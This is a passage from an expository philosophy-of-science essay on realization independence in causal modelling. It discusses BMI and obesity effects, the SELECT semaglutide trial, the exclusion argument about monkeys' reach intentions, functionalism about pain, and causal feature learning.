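where the sum is over the versions *k*. To derive this, split the group by version, replace each person's observed outcome with *Y*(*a*, *k*) by consistency, and use the absence of confounding to extend each average from the people who used version *k* to everyone with characteristics *c*.

The left-hand side does not contain *K*, so a researcher can calculate it without knowing anyone's method. But it describes the effect of assigning people a method at random, in the proportions already found among similar people with that BMI. To apply the figure elsewhere, the researcher would have to know that the proportions were the same there, or that all the methods had the same effect.

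VanderWeele and Hernán include coarsened variables among the cases where the version comes first. If a researcher records only whether people are obese, BMIs of 31 and 45 are two versions of "obese". These versions are realizers in the strict sense, because a person's exact BMI determines whether they count as obese. Exercise and smoking are ways of bringing about a BMI of 25 rather than realizers of it. This difference matters to the philosophical side of the dispute.

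### Body composition and side effects

A man who is 1.80 metres tall and weighs 81 kilograms has a BMI of 25, whether he carries 12 kilograms of fat or 28. These two body compositions are different realizers of the same BMI. Such differences are large in practice. *Semaglutide and cardiovascular outcomes by baseline and changes in adiposity measurements* (Deanfield, Lincoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed the SELECT trial of the weight-loss drug semaglutide. The 5,024 participants with a BMI below 30 had nearly the same BMI, with a mean of 28.6 and a standard deviation of 0.9. Their waists averaged 60% of their height, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. For someone 1.75 metres tall, that is a mean waist of 105 centimetres and a standard deviation of about 9 centimetres.

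The location of body fat matters as well as the amount. Deanfield and colleagues note that researchers have implicated visceral fat, the fat around the abdominal organs, as a cause of cardiovascular disease because it releases inflammatory substances. If visceral fat is more dangerous than muscle or fat under the skin, BMI violates realization independence in the same way as total cholesterol.

Methods of losing weight can also affect mortality through side effects. Exercise may strengthen the heart even if weight stays the same, surgery carries its own risks, and smoking causes cancer. Because of these effects, the imaginary trials would have different results even if all realizers of a BMI of 25 were equally healthy.

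Woodward's definition of an intervention excludes side effects, because it requires an intervention on BMI to affect mortality only through BMI. An exercise programme that strengthens the heart directly fails this test, as the piston did in the gas example. Dong calls such interventions *ham-handed*. But no definition can exclude differences in body composition, because even a perfect intervention on BMI leaves the person with some particular amount of fat and muscle.

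Applying this distinction requires deciding which changes are part of the variable. Muscle gained through exercise is part of a person's weight, so its effects on health are effects of a realizer, which Woodward does not count as a confounder. A fall in blood pressure is a side effect unless the change in weight caused it. Exercise can both build muscle and have side effects, so if an exercise trial and a diet trial give different results, we cannot tell from that difference alone whether the realizers or the side effects are responsible.

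Dong therefore thinks that Hernán and Taubman have not shown the effect of obesity to be ill-defined. Their trials' results might differ only because of side effects, which researchers can sometimes correct for. In the invented figures, exercise lowers mortality by 4 points and diet by 2. Suppose other studies found that, without weight loss, the same exercise lowers mortality by 2.5 points and the same change of diet by 0.5. If the effects simply add up, weight loss lowers mortality by 1.5 points in both trials.

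*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a related proposal by Yanovski and colleagues to randomly assign people to several treatments that reduce weight by different mechanisms. If health improves by similar amounts on all of them, it becomes more plausible that weight loss caused the improvement. Similar improvements would also be evidence against both large side effects and large differences between realizers, unless the two happened to cancel.

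Dong's practical case for coarse variables also applies here, because someone forecasting a country's mortality might prefer a few variables like obesity and hypertension to a long list of habits. But he accepts that if researchers cannot reliably separate the effect of obesity from the side effects, Hernán and Taubman are justified in calling the available interventions ill-defined.

### Pearl's reply

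The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the do( ) notation, thinks Hernán and Taubman confuse a state with the means of producing it. In Pearl (2018), *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?*, do(obesity = *x*) stands for a hypothetical, minimal intervention that sets obesity to *x* and leaves everything else intact, including the processes that respond to obesity. He imagines "Lady Nature" raising the fat content of a certain muscle by 1% directly, without using diet or exercise, and watching how the body reacts. The effect of a diet is a different quantity, expressed using do(diet = *z*).

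Pearl treats consistency as a theorem, because a structural model's equations determine one outcome for each person and each setting of the variables, however that setting came about. In his view, statisticians need to assume consistency only if they equate a state with the treatment that produces it, because the treatment's side effects are then mixed with the effect of the state.

Pearl also explains why it is useful to know the effect of an intervention that nobody can perform. A government may be unable to stop people from smoking, though it can ban cigarette advertisements. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking on cancer, because that effect is biological and stable across cultures, whereas the effect of a ban depends on how people respond to advertising. If smoking had no effect on cancer, a cigarette tax would not reduce cancer. Similarly, nobody can change the pressure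 in a tyre without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air, but drivers still talk sensibly about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy the road feels.

This is a good reply to the problem of side effects, and it agrees with Woodward, but it does not solve the problem of body composition. Pearl grants that BMI is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which scientists should ideally describe with a vector (a list of many factors), and he assumes that they can model the effects of the whole list. Setting every item on the list is one definite intervention, but setting BMI to 25 allows any list that gives that BMI. Pearl compares partly specified actions to the instruction "paint the wall red or blue", and says that they produce a range of values unless one makes further assumptions. Spirtes and Scheines gave the same answer for total cholesterol. The tyre is a persuasive example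 because the different molecular states with a given pressure push on the rubber with almost the same force, but it is a question for physiology whether bodies with the same BMI are alike in this way.

VanderWeele (2018) works within the potential outcomes framework but takes a view close to Pearl's. He calls a hypothetical intervention well defined when *X* = *x*, together with the state of the rest of the universe and the laws of nature, entails an outcome or a probability distribution over outcomes. Ambiguity comes from not specifying enough of that state. One could remove the ambiguity in BMI by specifying how much fat and muscle a person has and where the fat is, but the question would then be about the effects of fat and muscle.

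### How specific an intervention must be

Vandenbroucke and colleagues object to the whole approach, which they call the restricted potential outcomes approach. They say it limits epidemiology to interventions that people can carry out. Researchers considered high cholesterol a cause of heart disease long before statins could lower it effectively, and this belief gave them a reason to look for such drugs. A rule against studying causes that nobody can yet control would have discouraged that research.

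Their other main argument is that an intervention can always be specified further. Running, cycling, rugby and boxing may have very different effects on mortality, so "an hour of strenuous exercise a day" is vague in the same way as "a BMI of 25". A researcher who specifies running still has to consider sprinting and middle-distance running, then sprints of 100 and 200 metres, and so on. Sometimes the method hardly matters. Several kinds of drug lower blood pressure by different mechanisms, and patients generally benefit whichever one they take. Vandenbroucke and colleagues recommend pluralism, in which epidemiologists use whichever concept of causation suits the problem and ask which intervention a claim refers to only when the answer would help.

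Hernán, VanderWeele and two colleagues replied in a letter that interventions must be well defined but need not be humanly feasible. In their *Authors' Reply*, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) welcomed the clarification but complained that nobody had explained what makes an intervention well defined. They saw no reason to think an hour of daily exercise was better specified than a change in BMI from 35 to 25.

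Hernán had already suggested a criterion in a passage that Vandenbroucke and colleagues quote: a well-defined effect requires "a widely shared consensus about the relevant interventions". Researchers can therefore stop refining the intervention once experts agree that the remaining differences, such as whether a sprint is 100 or 200 metres, are irrelevant to mortality. Experts can be wrong about this, just as they can be wrong in judging that a list of confounders is complete.

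The criterion also weakens the case for treating BMI as a different kind of variable from exercise. For both, the question is whether the remaining differences have much effect on the outcome, and blood pressure appears to do well on this test even though it is a bodily state. On his Harvard web page, Hernán still gives the effect of obesity on mortality as an example of a question that people take for granted but that is not scientifically sound. His practical objection is that scientists cannot connect an ill-defined effect to a mechanism, and policymakers cannot turn it into a policy.

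### The SELECT trial

The SELECT trial gives an idea of how large these problems can be in practice. It randomly assigned 17,604 people to weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo. All were at least 45 years old and had cardiovascular disease and a BMI of at least 27, but not diabetes. The main outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular causes, so it measures mortality only in part. According to *Long-term weight loss effects of semaglutide in obesity without diabetes*, people on semaglutide had lost 10.2% of their weight and 7.7 centimetres from their waists after four years, compared with 1.5% and 1.3 centimetres on placebo. *GLP-1 receptor agonists beyond glycemic control* gives a hazard ratio of 0.80 for the main outcome, meaning that these events occurred at a 20% lower rate on semaglutide.

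Deanfield and colleagues found reasons to doubt that losing about 9% of one's weight lowers the risk by 20%. Among patients on semaglutide, those who lost more weight in the first 20 weeks did not have a lower risk afterwards, but those whose waists shrank more did. We would expect this if the risk depends on where the lost fat comes from, and the same weight loss can have different realizers.

Deanfield and colleagues then estimated how much of the benefit came from smaller waists. The hazard ratio for semaglutide was 0.80 in a model without waist measurements and 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.97) in a model that included each patient's latest change in waist circumference. If the drug worked only by shrinking waists, the second ratio should have been 1, meaning no further effect. They concluded that smaller waists accounted for about 33% of the benefit.

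The 33% is much less secure than the 20%. The trial randomized the drug, but it did not randomize changes in waist size, so people whose waists shrank may have differed in other ways. Several biases are possible:

- Illness can cause weight loss. In the placebo group, people who lost weight had a higher risk, probably for this reason. If illness also shrinks waists, the analysis underestimates the benefit of a smaller waist.
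- After week 20, the trial measured waists only once a year, and a tape measure is a crude guide to visceral fat. Such errors usually make a mediator look less important than it is.
- About a quarter of the patients on semaglutide stopped taking it early. Those who continued probably lost more from their waists and also received more of any other benefit of the drug, which would make waist size look more important than it is.

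*GLP-1 receptor agonists beyond glycemic control* mentions measurement error and unmeasured confounding, but describes the remaining 67% as a lower bound on the contribution of other mechanisms. That is hard to justify, since both biases would make the true contribution smaller than 67%. Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, funded the trial and took part in the analysis. It has a commercial interest in showing that the drug does more than reduce weight.

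Despite these doubts, the trial supports Hernán and Taubman's warning against attributing a treatment's effect to the weight loss it causes. Another treatment that caused the same weight loss might prevent many more or many fewer heart attacks. Pearl says that someone who knew obesity to be harmless should turn down a drug that reduces it, but this is sound only if the drug does nothing else. But Deanfield and colleagues could ask what share of the benefit came from reduced adiposity only because they treated a bodily state as a possible cause in its own right. They did roughly what Dong recommends, using a ham-handed intervention and trying to separate its effects.

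The answer also affects who receives the drug. Semaglutide's benefit was similar at every starting weight in the trial, and Deanfield and colleagues argue that health services may be wrong to restrict it by BMI or to require patients to reach a weight-loss target. A doctor who stopped prescribing it because a heart patient had lost little weight might be withdrawing a drug that was working.

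## Intentions, neurons and reaching movements

Cholesterol and BMI are poor summaries because they combine components that can have different effects. Woodward's example from psychology, a monkey's intention to reach for a particular target, may be a better summary. Many patterns of neural activity can realize the same intention, and plausibly they all lead to the same reach. Philosophers have discussed the case mainly because of an older worry that the neurons alone cause the movement and the intention causes nothing.

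### Decoding a reach

List and Menzies's *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* describes experiments in which Richard Andersen's group at the California Institute of Technology recorded individual neurons in the parietal reach region of monkeys' brains. This region encodes the goal of a planned reach, such as a piece of fruit in a certain place, while other areas encode how the limb should move. A computer program learned which neural activity went with which reach, then predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The group hopes to build devices that paralysed people can control by intending to reach for something.

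The program used firing rates, the average number of times each neuron fired per second. A rate leaves out timing, so a neuron that fires 20 times in a second has the same rate whether it fires at even intervals or in two quick bursts. If we divide the second into thousandths and allow at most one firing in each, there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to place one neuron's 20 firings. In this example, the realization map τ takes a detailed firing pattern to the intention that its rates indicate.

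The activity might instead reflect where the monkey is directing its attention. *Movement intention is better predicted than attention in the posterior parietal cortex* tests this in two monkeys by using neural activity to predict the locations of visual targets, as a marker of attention, and the monkeys' plans to reach or look in different directions. The activity predicted the locations significantly less well than it predicted plans for the same locations. Activity in the parietal reach region also predicted reaches better than it predicted eye movements. These results make it more reasonable to describe what the program decodes as an intention.

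### The exclusion argument

Suppose a monkey intends to reach for the left-hand target and does so. On this occasion, firing pattern *N*₁ realizes the intention, though *N*₂ or *N*₃ could have done so. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument implies that the intention did not cause the reach:

1. The intention is not identical to *N*₁, because other patterns can realize it. But it *supervenes* on the neural activity, meaning that it cannot change unless the neural activity changes.
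2. The reach is a physical event, and *N*₁ was causally sufficient for it.
3. If one property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect. This is the exclusion principle.
4. Therefore the intention did not cause the reach.

Kim argues against non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones, are not identical to them, and still have effects. A defender of this view might say that the reach has two sufficient causes, as when two members of a firing squad both hit the victim. Kim replies that effects do not systematically have more causes than they need. List and Menzies also reject the comparison. We can ask whether the victim would have died if only one marksman had fired, but we cannot ask whether the reach would have occurred if *N*₁ had occurred without the intention.

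*Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (Woodward 2008) compares the monkey to a heated gas. It seems wrong to say that a particular molecular arrangement, rather than the higher temperature, was responsible for the gas's higher pressure. For the same reason, Woodward thinks it is wrong to regard *N*₁ as the real cause of the reach. *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* (Rellihan 2024) reports that Woodward also holds that the choice between the intention and its realizer has "no coherent 'interventionist' interpretation". To compare their contributions, an experimenter would have to change the intention while holding the firing pattern fixed, which is impossible.

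### Making a difference

List and Menzies reply to Kim with an explicit account of causation. On their account, *F* makes a difference to *G* when

- (i) *G* is present in all the closest situations in which *F* is present;
- (ii) *G* is absent in all the closest situations in which *F* is absent.

The closest situations are those most similar to the actual one in relevant respects. There can be several, even when *F* is actually present. If the actual situation were the only closest one, condition (i) would hold automatically whenever *F* and *G* both occurred.

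The two conditions require a cause to be neither too broad nor too narrow. Suppose a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. Citing "more than 50 milligrams" as the cause fails condition (i), because a dose of 100 would not have worked. Citing "exactly 150 milligrams" fails condition (ii), because a dose of 200 would also have worked. Citing "at least 150 milligrams" satisfies both.

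Now suppose the monkey's intention makes a difference to its reach. Does *N*₁ make a difference too?

1. *N*₁ satisfies condition (i). It is actually present, so the closest situations with *N*₁ are among the closest situations with the intention, and the monkey reaches left in all of those.
2. Everything therefore depends on condition (ii), that is, on what the monkey would do without *N*₁.
3. In some of the closest situations without *N*₁, the monkey may also lack the intention. It does not reach left in these, because the intention makes a difference.
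4. In others, *N*₂ or *N*₃ may realize the same intention. If the monkey still reaches left in at least one of these, *N*₁ fails condition (ii) and does not make a difference to the reach.

List and Menzies call the relation between intention and reach *realization-insensitive* when the monkey still reaches left in at least one situation of the kind described in step 4. If they are right, an intention that causes a reach excludes its own realizer as a cause exactly when the relation is realization-insensitive. Kim's principle then rules out the neurons as a cause of the reach, rather than the intention.

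If the monkey made some very specific movement only when *N*₁ occurred, and *N*₂ and *N*₃ were close alternatives, *N*₁ would be the cause instead of the intention. Both can be causes only if *N*₁ is present in all the closest situations with the intention and if the reach would not occur in the nearest situations where another pattern realized the intention. List and Menzies conclude that whether a higher-level cause excludes a lower-level one depends on the system, and that nobody can establish it by reflection alone.

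Realization-insensitivity requires less than realization independence, since one nearby alternative pattern with the same effect is enough. But if many alternative patterns count as closest, condition (i) already requires the monkey to reach left with all of them. How much the two requirements differ in practice therefore depends on which patterns count as close.

List and Menzies assume that other realizers of the intention are usually close, and defend this by pointing to how people judge causes. People expect a causal claim to survive small changes in circumstances. Shooting someone at point-blank range, for example, would kill them even if many of the details were different. In an example from the philosopher David Lewis, a letter of recommendation wins someone a job, the losing candidate moves to a distant city and marries there, and a descendant of that marriage dies. Without the letter,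 the descendant would never have existed. Yet people hesitate to say that the letter caused the death, because slight changes along the way would have broken the connection.

Kim can object that by "causation" he means that the cause produces or generates its effect. List and Menzies find this notion unclear. If it means only that the cause reliably guarantees the effect, then taking a contraceptive pill would wrongly count as causing a man not to become pregnant.

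### Two causes or one

Woodward also thinks the intention causes the reach, but he does not accept that it excludes the firing pattern as a cause. Rellihan attributes this largely to Woodward's very permissive account of causation, on which a single intervention that changes the effect is enough. Replacing *N*₁ with a pattern that realizes the intention to reach right would change the reach, so the firing pattern is a cause, even though replacing *N*₁ with *N*₂ would not change it. In *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* (2014), Woodward defends this kind of treatment against the one Menzies and List prefer.

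Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of variable. List and Menzies ask what happens if *N*₁ is absent. That absence can be realized by another pattern for the same intention, a pattern for a different intention, or no relevant activity at all. Some of these lead to a left-hand reach and others do not, so removing *N*₁ is an ambiguous manipulation. Woodward's variable has a separate value for each pattern, so setting it is unambiguous. The two sides could agree about what the monkey would do under every firing pattern and still disagree about whether to call *N*₁ a cause.

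### Proportionality

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck at all and only red objects. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but naming scarlet as the cause wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson target. Yablo concluded that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning specific enough to bring it about but no more specific.

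Woodward adapted this requirement to variables. In the 2010 version that Franklin-Hall quotes, a causal claim should convey accurate information about when each state of the effect would occur, and no other information. Different values of the cause should therefore go with different values of the effect. Realization independence requires only that all realizers of the same value have the same effect. The pigeon shows how the two requirements differ:

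| Values of the cause | Realization-independent? | Proportional? |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured, not coloured | No: red and blue are both coloured | No |
| Scarlet, not scarlet | No: crimson and cyan are both not scarlet | No |
| Scarlet, crimson, cyan and every other shade | Yes | No: scarlet and crimson have the same effect |
| Red, not red | Yes | Yes |
| Scarlet, cyan | Yes | Yes |

A variable that distinguishes every shade is fine enough to be realization-independent, but finer than necessary. A variable that distinguishes every firing pattern would also be finer than necessary as a cause of reaching.

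The last row of the table gives Franklin-Hall's objection. Changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the pigeon from pecking, and each colour corresponds to one value of the effect. The scarlet–cyan variable is therefore as proportional as the red–not-red variable, although it covers only two shades. Similarly, a variable whose only values were *N*₁ and one particular pattern for reaching right would be as proportional as the intention. Franklin-Hall concludes that proportionality does not favour high-level explanations.

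Franklin-Hall considers adding a requirement of *exhaustivity*, that the cause should cover every way in which the effect might come about. This excludes the scarlet–cyan variable, but it favours explanations that are too broad. If food, a tickle under the chin or electrical stimulation of the cerebellum would also make the pigeon peck, the best explanation would cite "a red target, food, a tickle or stimulation", which is not how scientists explain things. She argues that trading off exhaustivity against the stability of a causal relationship doesn't solve the problem either, and that interventionists need stricter rules about what counts as a good variable.

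Woodward's later formulation, as Rellihan presents it, bases the autonomy of high-level causes on conditional irrelevance. Once we know whether the target is red, its shade makes no further difference to whether the pigeon pecks. This justifies leaving out the shade without implying that the scarlet–cyan explanation is defective, so Franklin-Hall's first example is no longer a problem. But the long disjunctive cause also meets this condition, because the pigeon pecks whichever item on the list it gets. Scientists can therefore use conditional irrelevance to check whether a coarse variable omits anything important, but not to choose the best variable among those that pass.

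### Holding the neurons fixed

Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, derives his objection to high-level causes, an interventionist version of the exclusion argument, from the definition of an intervention that Woodward gave in 2003. A variable *I* can be used to intervene on *X* with respect to *Y* only if

- *I* causes *X*;
- *I* can override the other causes of *X*;
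- *I* affects *Y*, if at all, only through *X*;
- *I* is statistically independent of every cause of *Y* that lies on a path that does not go through *X*.

Let *X* be the intention and *Y* the reach. The firing pattern causes the reach, but not by causing the intention, because the intention supervenes on the pattern and supervenience is not a causal relation. The pattern therefore lies on a separate causal path, and an intervention on the intention must be independent of it. No such intervention is possible, because the intention cannot change without a change in the pattern. So on Woodward's 2003 definitions, the intention does not cause the reach. Omitting the pattern from the model does not help, because the last condition applies to all causes of *Y*, whether or not the model includes them. Unlike Kim's argument, this one does not assume that effects rarely have more causes than they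 need.

In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) replies that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. He later based this reply on *independent fixability*, his requirement that causes and effects be distinct, which he applies to all the variables in a causal model. An intention and the pattern that realizes it do not meet this requirement, so holding the pattern fixed is not a fair way to test the intention's influence.

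An example about cholesterol makes this reply more convincing. Suppose a model of clogged arteries includes LDL, HDL and total cholesterol as three separate causes. Nobody can change LDL while holding the other two fixed, because LDL is the total minus HDL. As Rellihan points out, the usual test would then imply that LDL has no effect on the arteries. It is more sensible to conclude that the model should not treat all three as separate causes.

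Baumgartner accepts that revised definitions by Woodward and others make interventionism compatible with mental causation. But he notes that many non-reductive physicalists also want experimental evidence that mental states have physical effects. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, for example, proposed changing a mental state while holding fixed only the common causes of that state and the behaviour. Any such experiment also changes the neurons, so someone who credits the neurons alone would predict the same result. An experimenter could show that different neural patterns for the same intention lead to the same reach. We could then ignore the differences between those patterns, but this would not prove that the intention does anything in addition to the neurons.

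### Which variables a model can omit

Alexander Gebharter reached Baumgartner's conclusion from the probabilities in causal graphs. *Antireductionist Interventionism* (Stern and Eva 2020) reconstructs his argument and replies to it. In a simplified version, the graph has a supervenience arrow from the firing pattern to the intention and a causal arrow from the pattern to the reach. The question is whether there should also be an arrow from the intention to the reach.

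The Causal Markov Principle, extended to graphs with both kinds of arrow, permits leaving out the arrow from the intention to the reach if the two are independent given the pattern. They must be, because the pattern fixes the value of the intention, and something that cannot vary cannot be correlated with anything. A second principle, minimality, forbids arrows that the graph can do without. The intention therefore has no arrow to the reach and seems to cause nothing. As Stern and Eva note, the argument does not need the premise that physical events always have sufficient physical causes.

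Stern and Eva reply that an arrow can be missing from one acceptable graph even though the causal relation exists. This happens when two effects cancel exactly, as with the drug that raises blood pressure directly and lowers it through weight loss. They therefore require a cause to have an arrow to its effect in at least one acceptable graph, not in all of them. A graph with only the intention and the reach has an arrow between them because the two are correlated.

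That graph satisfies the usual rule that a graph must not omit a common cause of its variables. The firing pattern causes the reach but only realizes the intention, so it is not a common cause of the two. Someone on Kim's side could propose a stricter rule that also prohibits omitting a realizer of one variable that causes another. Total cholesterol seems to support the stricter rule, because researchers who omit HDL and LDL get unreliable results. But the rule would also imply that temperature and intentions have no effects.

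Stern and Eva propose an intermediate rule, *difference maker sufficiency*. It allows a graph to omit the realizer if, given the high-level variable, the realizer carries no further information about the other variables. Total cholesterol fails this test when the outcome is heart disease. The rule amounts to a statistical form of realization independence, and whether a variable satisfies it also depends on the outcome. For example, jade can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite. Which mineral a piece is made of matters for predicting whether it will scratch a steel nail, but not for predicting its price as jewellery if buyers don't know the difference.

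Real variables rarely pass such a test exactly. Economists think productivity affects growth, but productivity depends on hours worked and the value of the output, and Stern and Eva doubt that it captures everything about these two that matters to growth. They have some sympathy with this objection, and say that their reply to Kim works just as well with the usual rule. They have shown that the probabilities alone are not enough to conclude that intentions are causally idle. That conclusion also requires a rule about what a graph may omit, and the stricter rule begs the question against anyone who already believes in high-level causes.

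The argument also requires the pattern to fix the intention with certainty. If the pattern only made an intention probable, the intention could still vary once the pattern was known, and might be correlated with the reach. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, have since developed what they consider the strongest interventionist exclusion argument and described how it could be overcome.

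### What recordings leave open

Most of this debate assumes that *N*₁, *N*₂ and *N*₃ would lead to the same reach. Andersen's recordings make this plausible but do not establish it. The program was wrong almost a third of the time. It may have had data from too few neurons, or the monkeys may sometimes have changed their plans. Or the timing of the firings, which the rates leave out, may also affect the reach. In that case, patterns with the same rates would not be interchangeable.

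Even if activity in the parietal reach region predicted reaches perfectly, changing that activity might not change the reach, because the region might only carry a copy of a plan that controls the arm from elsewhere. Recordings also include only the patterns that the monkeys' brains happen to produce, and other patterns with the same firing rates might have different effects. Similarly, heating a gas in a bath doesn't show what would happen if its molecules all moved straight up and down.

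A better test would stimulate the neurons directly. The experimenter would impose several patterns that differ in timing but are decoded by the program as the same intention, and check whether the monkey reaches for the same target each time. Imposing patterns with different rates would show whether the region influences the reach at all. The results could still be hard to interpret, because stimulation might spread to other neurons and affect the arm by another route. It might also produce patterns that never occur naturally, and researchers would have to decide whether results from those patterns should count against the claim.

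The experimenter would also need to decide in advance which patterns count as which intention. List and Menzies describe the monkeys' intentions as "revealed in their movements". Suppose an imposed pattern has the firing rates for reaching left, but the monkey reaches right. If the movement reveals the intention, the experimenter could say that the pattern realized an intention to reach right, and no result could count against realization independence. The experimenter could avoid this by fitting the program to earlier recordings and then leaving it unchanged.

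There may also be no such state to decode. Many neuroscientists and philosophers assume that intentions cause immediate actions, but Schurger and Uithol (2014) challenge this. They distinguish such intentions from everyday intentions about future actions, such as visiting a friend next week. If they are right, the program may predict reaches successfully even though τ does not assign each pattern to a real intention.

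### Pain in humans and octopuses

Defining an intention by the movement it causes would be a version of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever state has certain typical causes and effects. On a simple functionalist account, pain is the state that results from tissue damage and causes avoidance behaviour. Philosophers usually suppose that in humans this state is the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. Rellihan argues that functional properties fail both of Woodward's conditions on high-level causes, independent fixability and conditional irrelevance.

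Independent fixability requires that one intervention could produce pain while another prevented avoidance behaviour. A surgeon could prevent avoidance while the C-fibres fire by cutting the nerves that lead from them to the muscles. But if a state must cause avoidance to be pain, whatever remains after the operation is not pain. Pain and avoidance are therefore not distinct enough for one to cause the other. Since functionalism defines pain as a cause of avoidance, Rellihan regards this as a contradiction in the theory.

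Conditional irrelevance fails for a different reason. Functionalists think that humans, octopuses and cyborgs could all be in pain, despite having very different nervous systems. If the realizers of pain all had the same effect, we could replace the relevant state in a human with the corresponding state of a cyborg, and the person would still pull their hand away from a flame. Rellihan thinks a seizure or death is much more likely. Temperature passes the same test even across different substances, because two gases at the same temperature can mix without changing the thermometer reading, provided they do not react. Rellihan also accepts that the monkeys' intentions pass the test, because he thinks firing patterns with the same aggregate rates are interchangeable.

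A functionalist could describe the effect more coarsely, so that pain causes avoidance behaviour of some kind, whether in an arm or a tentacle. Rellihan replies that this makes high-level causation too easy to find, since one could equally say that "a hurricane or a fire" causes "a flood or smoke". Franklin-Hall's disjunctive explanation of the pigeon's behaviour has the same fault.

Rellihan finds a second failure of conditional irrelevance, even within a single species. On the functionalist definition, C-fibre firing and the right causal connections together realize pain. Suppose someone cuts the connection between tissue damage and the C-fibres just as the fibres are about to fire. The firing no longer counts as pain, because tissue damage no longer causes it, but the person still pulls away. The connection to tissue damage is therefore part of what realizes pain but contributes nothing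 to the avoidance, much as HDL would contribute nothing to the effect of total cholesterol if only LDL affected the arteries.

The octopus and the cyborg are a problem mainly for claims about pain in general. Interventionist claims are relative to background circumstances, which can include having a human body. In humans, the different firing patterns that realize pain might all have the same effect, as the monkeys' patterns are supposed to. Rellihan considers this kind of restriction and replies that it replaces pain with several separate causes, such as pain in humans and pain in octopuses. Woodward could accept that result, because he allows that a high-level variable's effect may be uniform only within a limited range. Functionalists would find it harder to accept, since they introduced multiple realizability to explain how an octopus and a human could be in the same mental state.

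## Pacific winds and sea temperature: constructing variables that meet the condition

The question in each case so far was whether a variable people already used, such as total cholesterol or an intention, has realizers that all have the same effect. Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt instead start with detailed measurements, using a method they call causal feature learning. They put two states in the same group exactly when the states have the same effect, so a high-level variable that records the group satisfies realization independence by construction. In 2016, with Tobias Bischoff, they applied the method to maps of wind and sea temperature in the Pacific to test whether it would identify El Niño without information about when past El Niños occurred.

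### Grouping states by their effects

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, introduced the method for images that influence behaviour. Let *I* be an image and *T* a behaviour that may follow it. The notation man(*I* = *i*) stands for an intervention that changes the pixels to those of image *i* and directly affects nothing else. Two images *i* and *j* belong to the same *causal class* when

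P(*T* | man(*I* = *i*)) = P(*T* | man(*I* = *j*)).

This is the equation for realization independence. In the cholesterol example, τ was chosen before the equation was tested, so the equation could turn out to be false. Here the equation defines the classes, and τ is the function that assigns each image to its class.

This example with four images is adapted from one in the paper, but the story and numbers are made up. A volunteer watches a screen and sometimes presses a button. Before each trial, a computer tosses two coins. The first determines whether it shows a horizontal bar. The second determines whether it sounds a tone, and whenever the tone sounds, the computer also shows a vertical bar. The horizontal bar and the tone both make the volunteer more likely to press, but the vertical bar has no effect. Without the tone, the probability of a press is 0.1 with no horizontal bar and 0.5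 with one. With the tone, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.8.

| Image | Probability of a press when the image occurs | Probability when an experimenter imposes the image |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The middle column gives the figures observed in ordinary trials. The last column gives the figures when an experimenter chooses the image and leaves the tone to chance. Imposing a vertical bar alone therefore gives (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25, the same as imposing a blank screen. There are two causal classes, and the high-level cause *C* records whether the image has a horizontal bar. The vertical bar helps to predict a press but does not cause one.

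Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, define do(*C* = *c*) as imposing any image in class *c*. The definition of a class makes this manipulation unambiguous. They also prove that the causal classes are the coarsest description that loses no causal information. Merging the two classes above would combine probabilities of 0.25 and 0.65, and splitting either would add a distinction that makes no difference to the volunteer.

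This deals with part of Franklin-Hall's pigeon objection. If we start with every shade, the method cannot give the scarlet–cyan variable, because the classes have to cover all of them. But her long disjunctive cause returns if the initial states also include food and tickling, so a researcher still has to choose which states to start with.

The 2015 paper also groups outcomes, putting two detailed outcomes together when they are equally probable under every intervention on the cause. In a simulated experiment, images with horizontal or vertical bars affected 100 neurons. A horizontal bar produced a pulse of joint activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar produced a 30-hertz rhythm with probability 0.8. Half the neurons did not respond to the images but fell into a separate rhythm half the time. Given 10,000 images and the simulated responses, the algorithm recovered the four classes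 of image (neither bar, either one, or both) and the four classes of response, which did not depend on the separate rhythm. Grouping the recordings by similarity alone would have split each true class of response in two.

As with cholesterol, the right grouping depends on the outcome. A researcher who cares only about the pulse can merge the four classes of image into two, with and without a horizontal bar. Grouping them by the vertical bar instead gives an ambiguous manipulation, because an image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0.8 if it also has a horizontal bar, and never if it does not.

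The simulation contained coarse classes because the researchers had built them in. Exact matches are rare among arbitrary assignments of probabilities, as with the determinate effects of total cholesterol. Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* that scientists who use high-level variables must be assuming that the matches hold at least approximately.

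### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Finding the causal classes directly would require an experiment on every state, which is slow for images and impossible for the winds over an ocean. Observational data are easier to get, but they give a different grouping, the observational partition, which puts two images in the same class when P(*T* | *I* = *i*) = P(*T* | *I* = *j*). In the button example, the four images have four different observed probabilities, so each forms its own observational class. The causal partition merges these into two classes. It is a *coarsening* of the observational partition, meaning that it never splits an observational class.

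According to the Causal Coarsening Theorem, this is almost always so. An experimenter can therefore proceed in three steps:

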